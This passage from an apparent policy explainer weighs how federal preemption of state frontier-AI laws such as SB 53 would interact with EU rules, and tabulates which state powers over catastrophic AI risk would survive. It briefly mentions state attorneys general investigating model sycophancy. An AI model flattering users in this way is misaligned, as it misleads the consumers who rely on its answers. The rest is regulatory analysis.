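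A developer can avoid the EU's rules by not releasing a model there. Meta withheld a multimodal model from the EU in 2024 because it considered the regulatory environment too unpredictable. But the EU is a large market, and a company that writes a safety framework to comply with EU rules will probably follow it at home too.

Americans would lose some public disclosure if they had to rely on European rules. Companies give their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission, but they have to publish summaries only where that helps manage the risk. If Congress preempted SB 53 without replacing it, OpenAI would still have to give the EU a framework, but no law would require it to publish that framework. American voters would also have no say if European officials loosened the rules. Congress can't repeal a European law, but Washington can press Europe to loosen it in trade talks.

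### Which powers would survive?

The White House's framework would preserve traditional state powers over fraud, child protection and consumer protection, but Tech Times points out that a broad preemption clause could still restrict state investigations. An attorney general investigating sycophancy is examining both how a company treats consumers and how it trains a model, and a developer could argue that the state has authority over only the first.

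The table's entries for preemption assume the terms of the FRONTIER Act and are inferred from its text. A ban like the moratorium proposed in 2025 would remove more rules, including many on child safety and employment that single out AI.

| Body or power | Under a federal stalemate | Under preemption of state frontier laws | Could it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, using consumer protection and nuisance law | Can investigate and sue | Survives for deception; unclear for court orders that amount to new testing or reporting duties | Yes in cases like California's; hardly at all in the chatbot suits |
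| Courts, in injury suits | Can award damages and sometimes order changes | Probably survives | Somewhat, but weakest for the largest disasters |
| Governors' safety recommendations | Need the legislature to become binding | Testing and reporting duties fall; shutdown powers and caps on AI research unclear | Yes, if enacted |
| State purchasing rules | Bind companies that sell to the state | Survives | Not as California has written them; possibly with model evaluations as a condition |
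| Registered private auditors | Available, but no California law requires their use | Voluntary checks survive; a state duty to use them for catastrophic risk falls | Only at companies that volunteer, unless a law requires them |
| Child safety, employment and data center laws | Stay in force and spread | Mostly survive | No, or negligibly |
| Gene synthesis screening | Stays in force | Survives | Yes, for biological weapons |
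| European Union | Binds developers that offer models in Europe | Survives, because Congress can't displace it | Yes |
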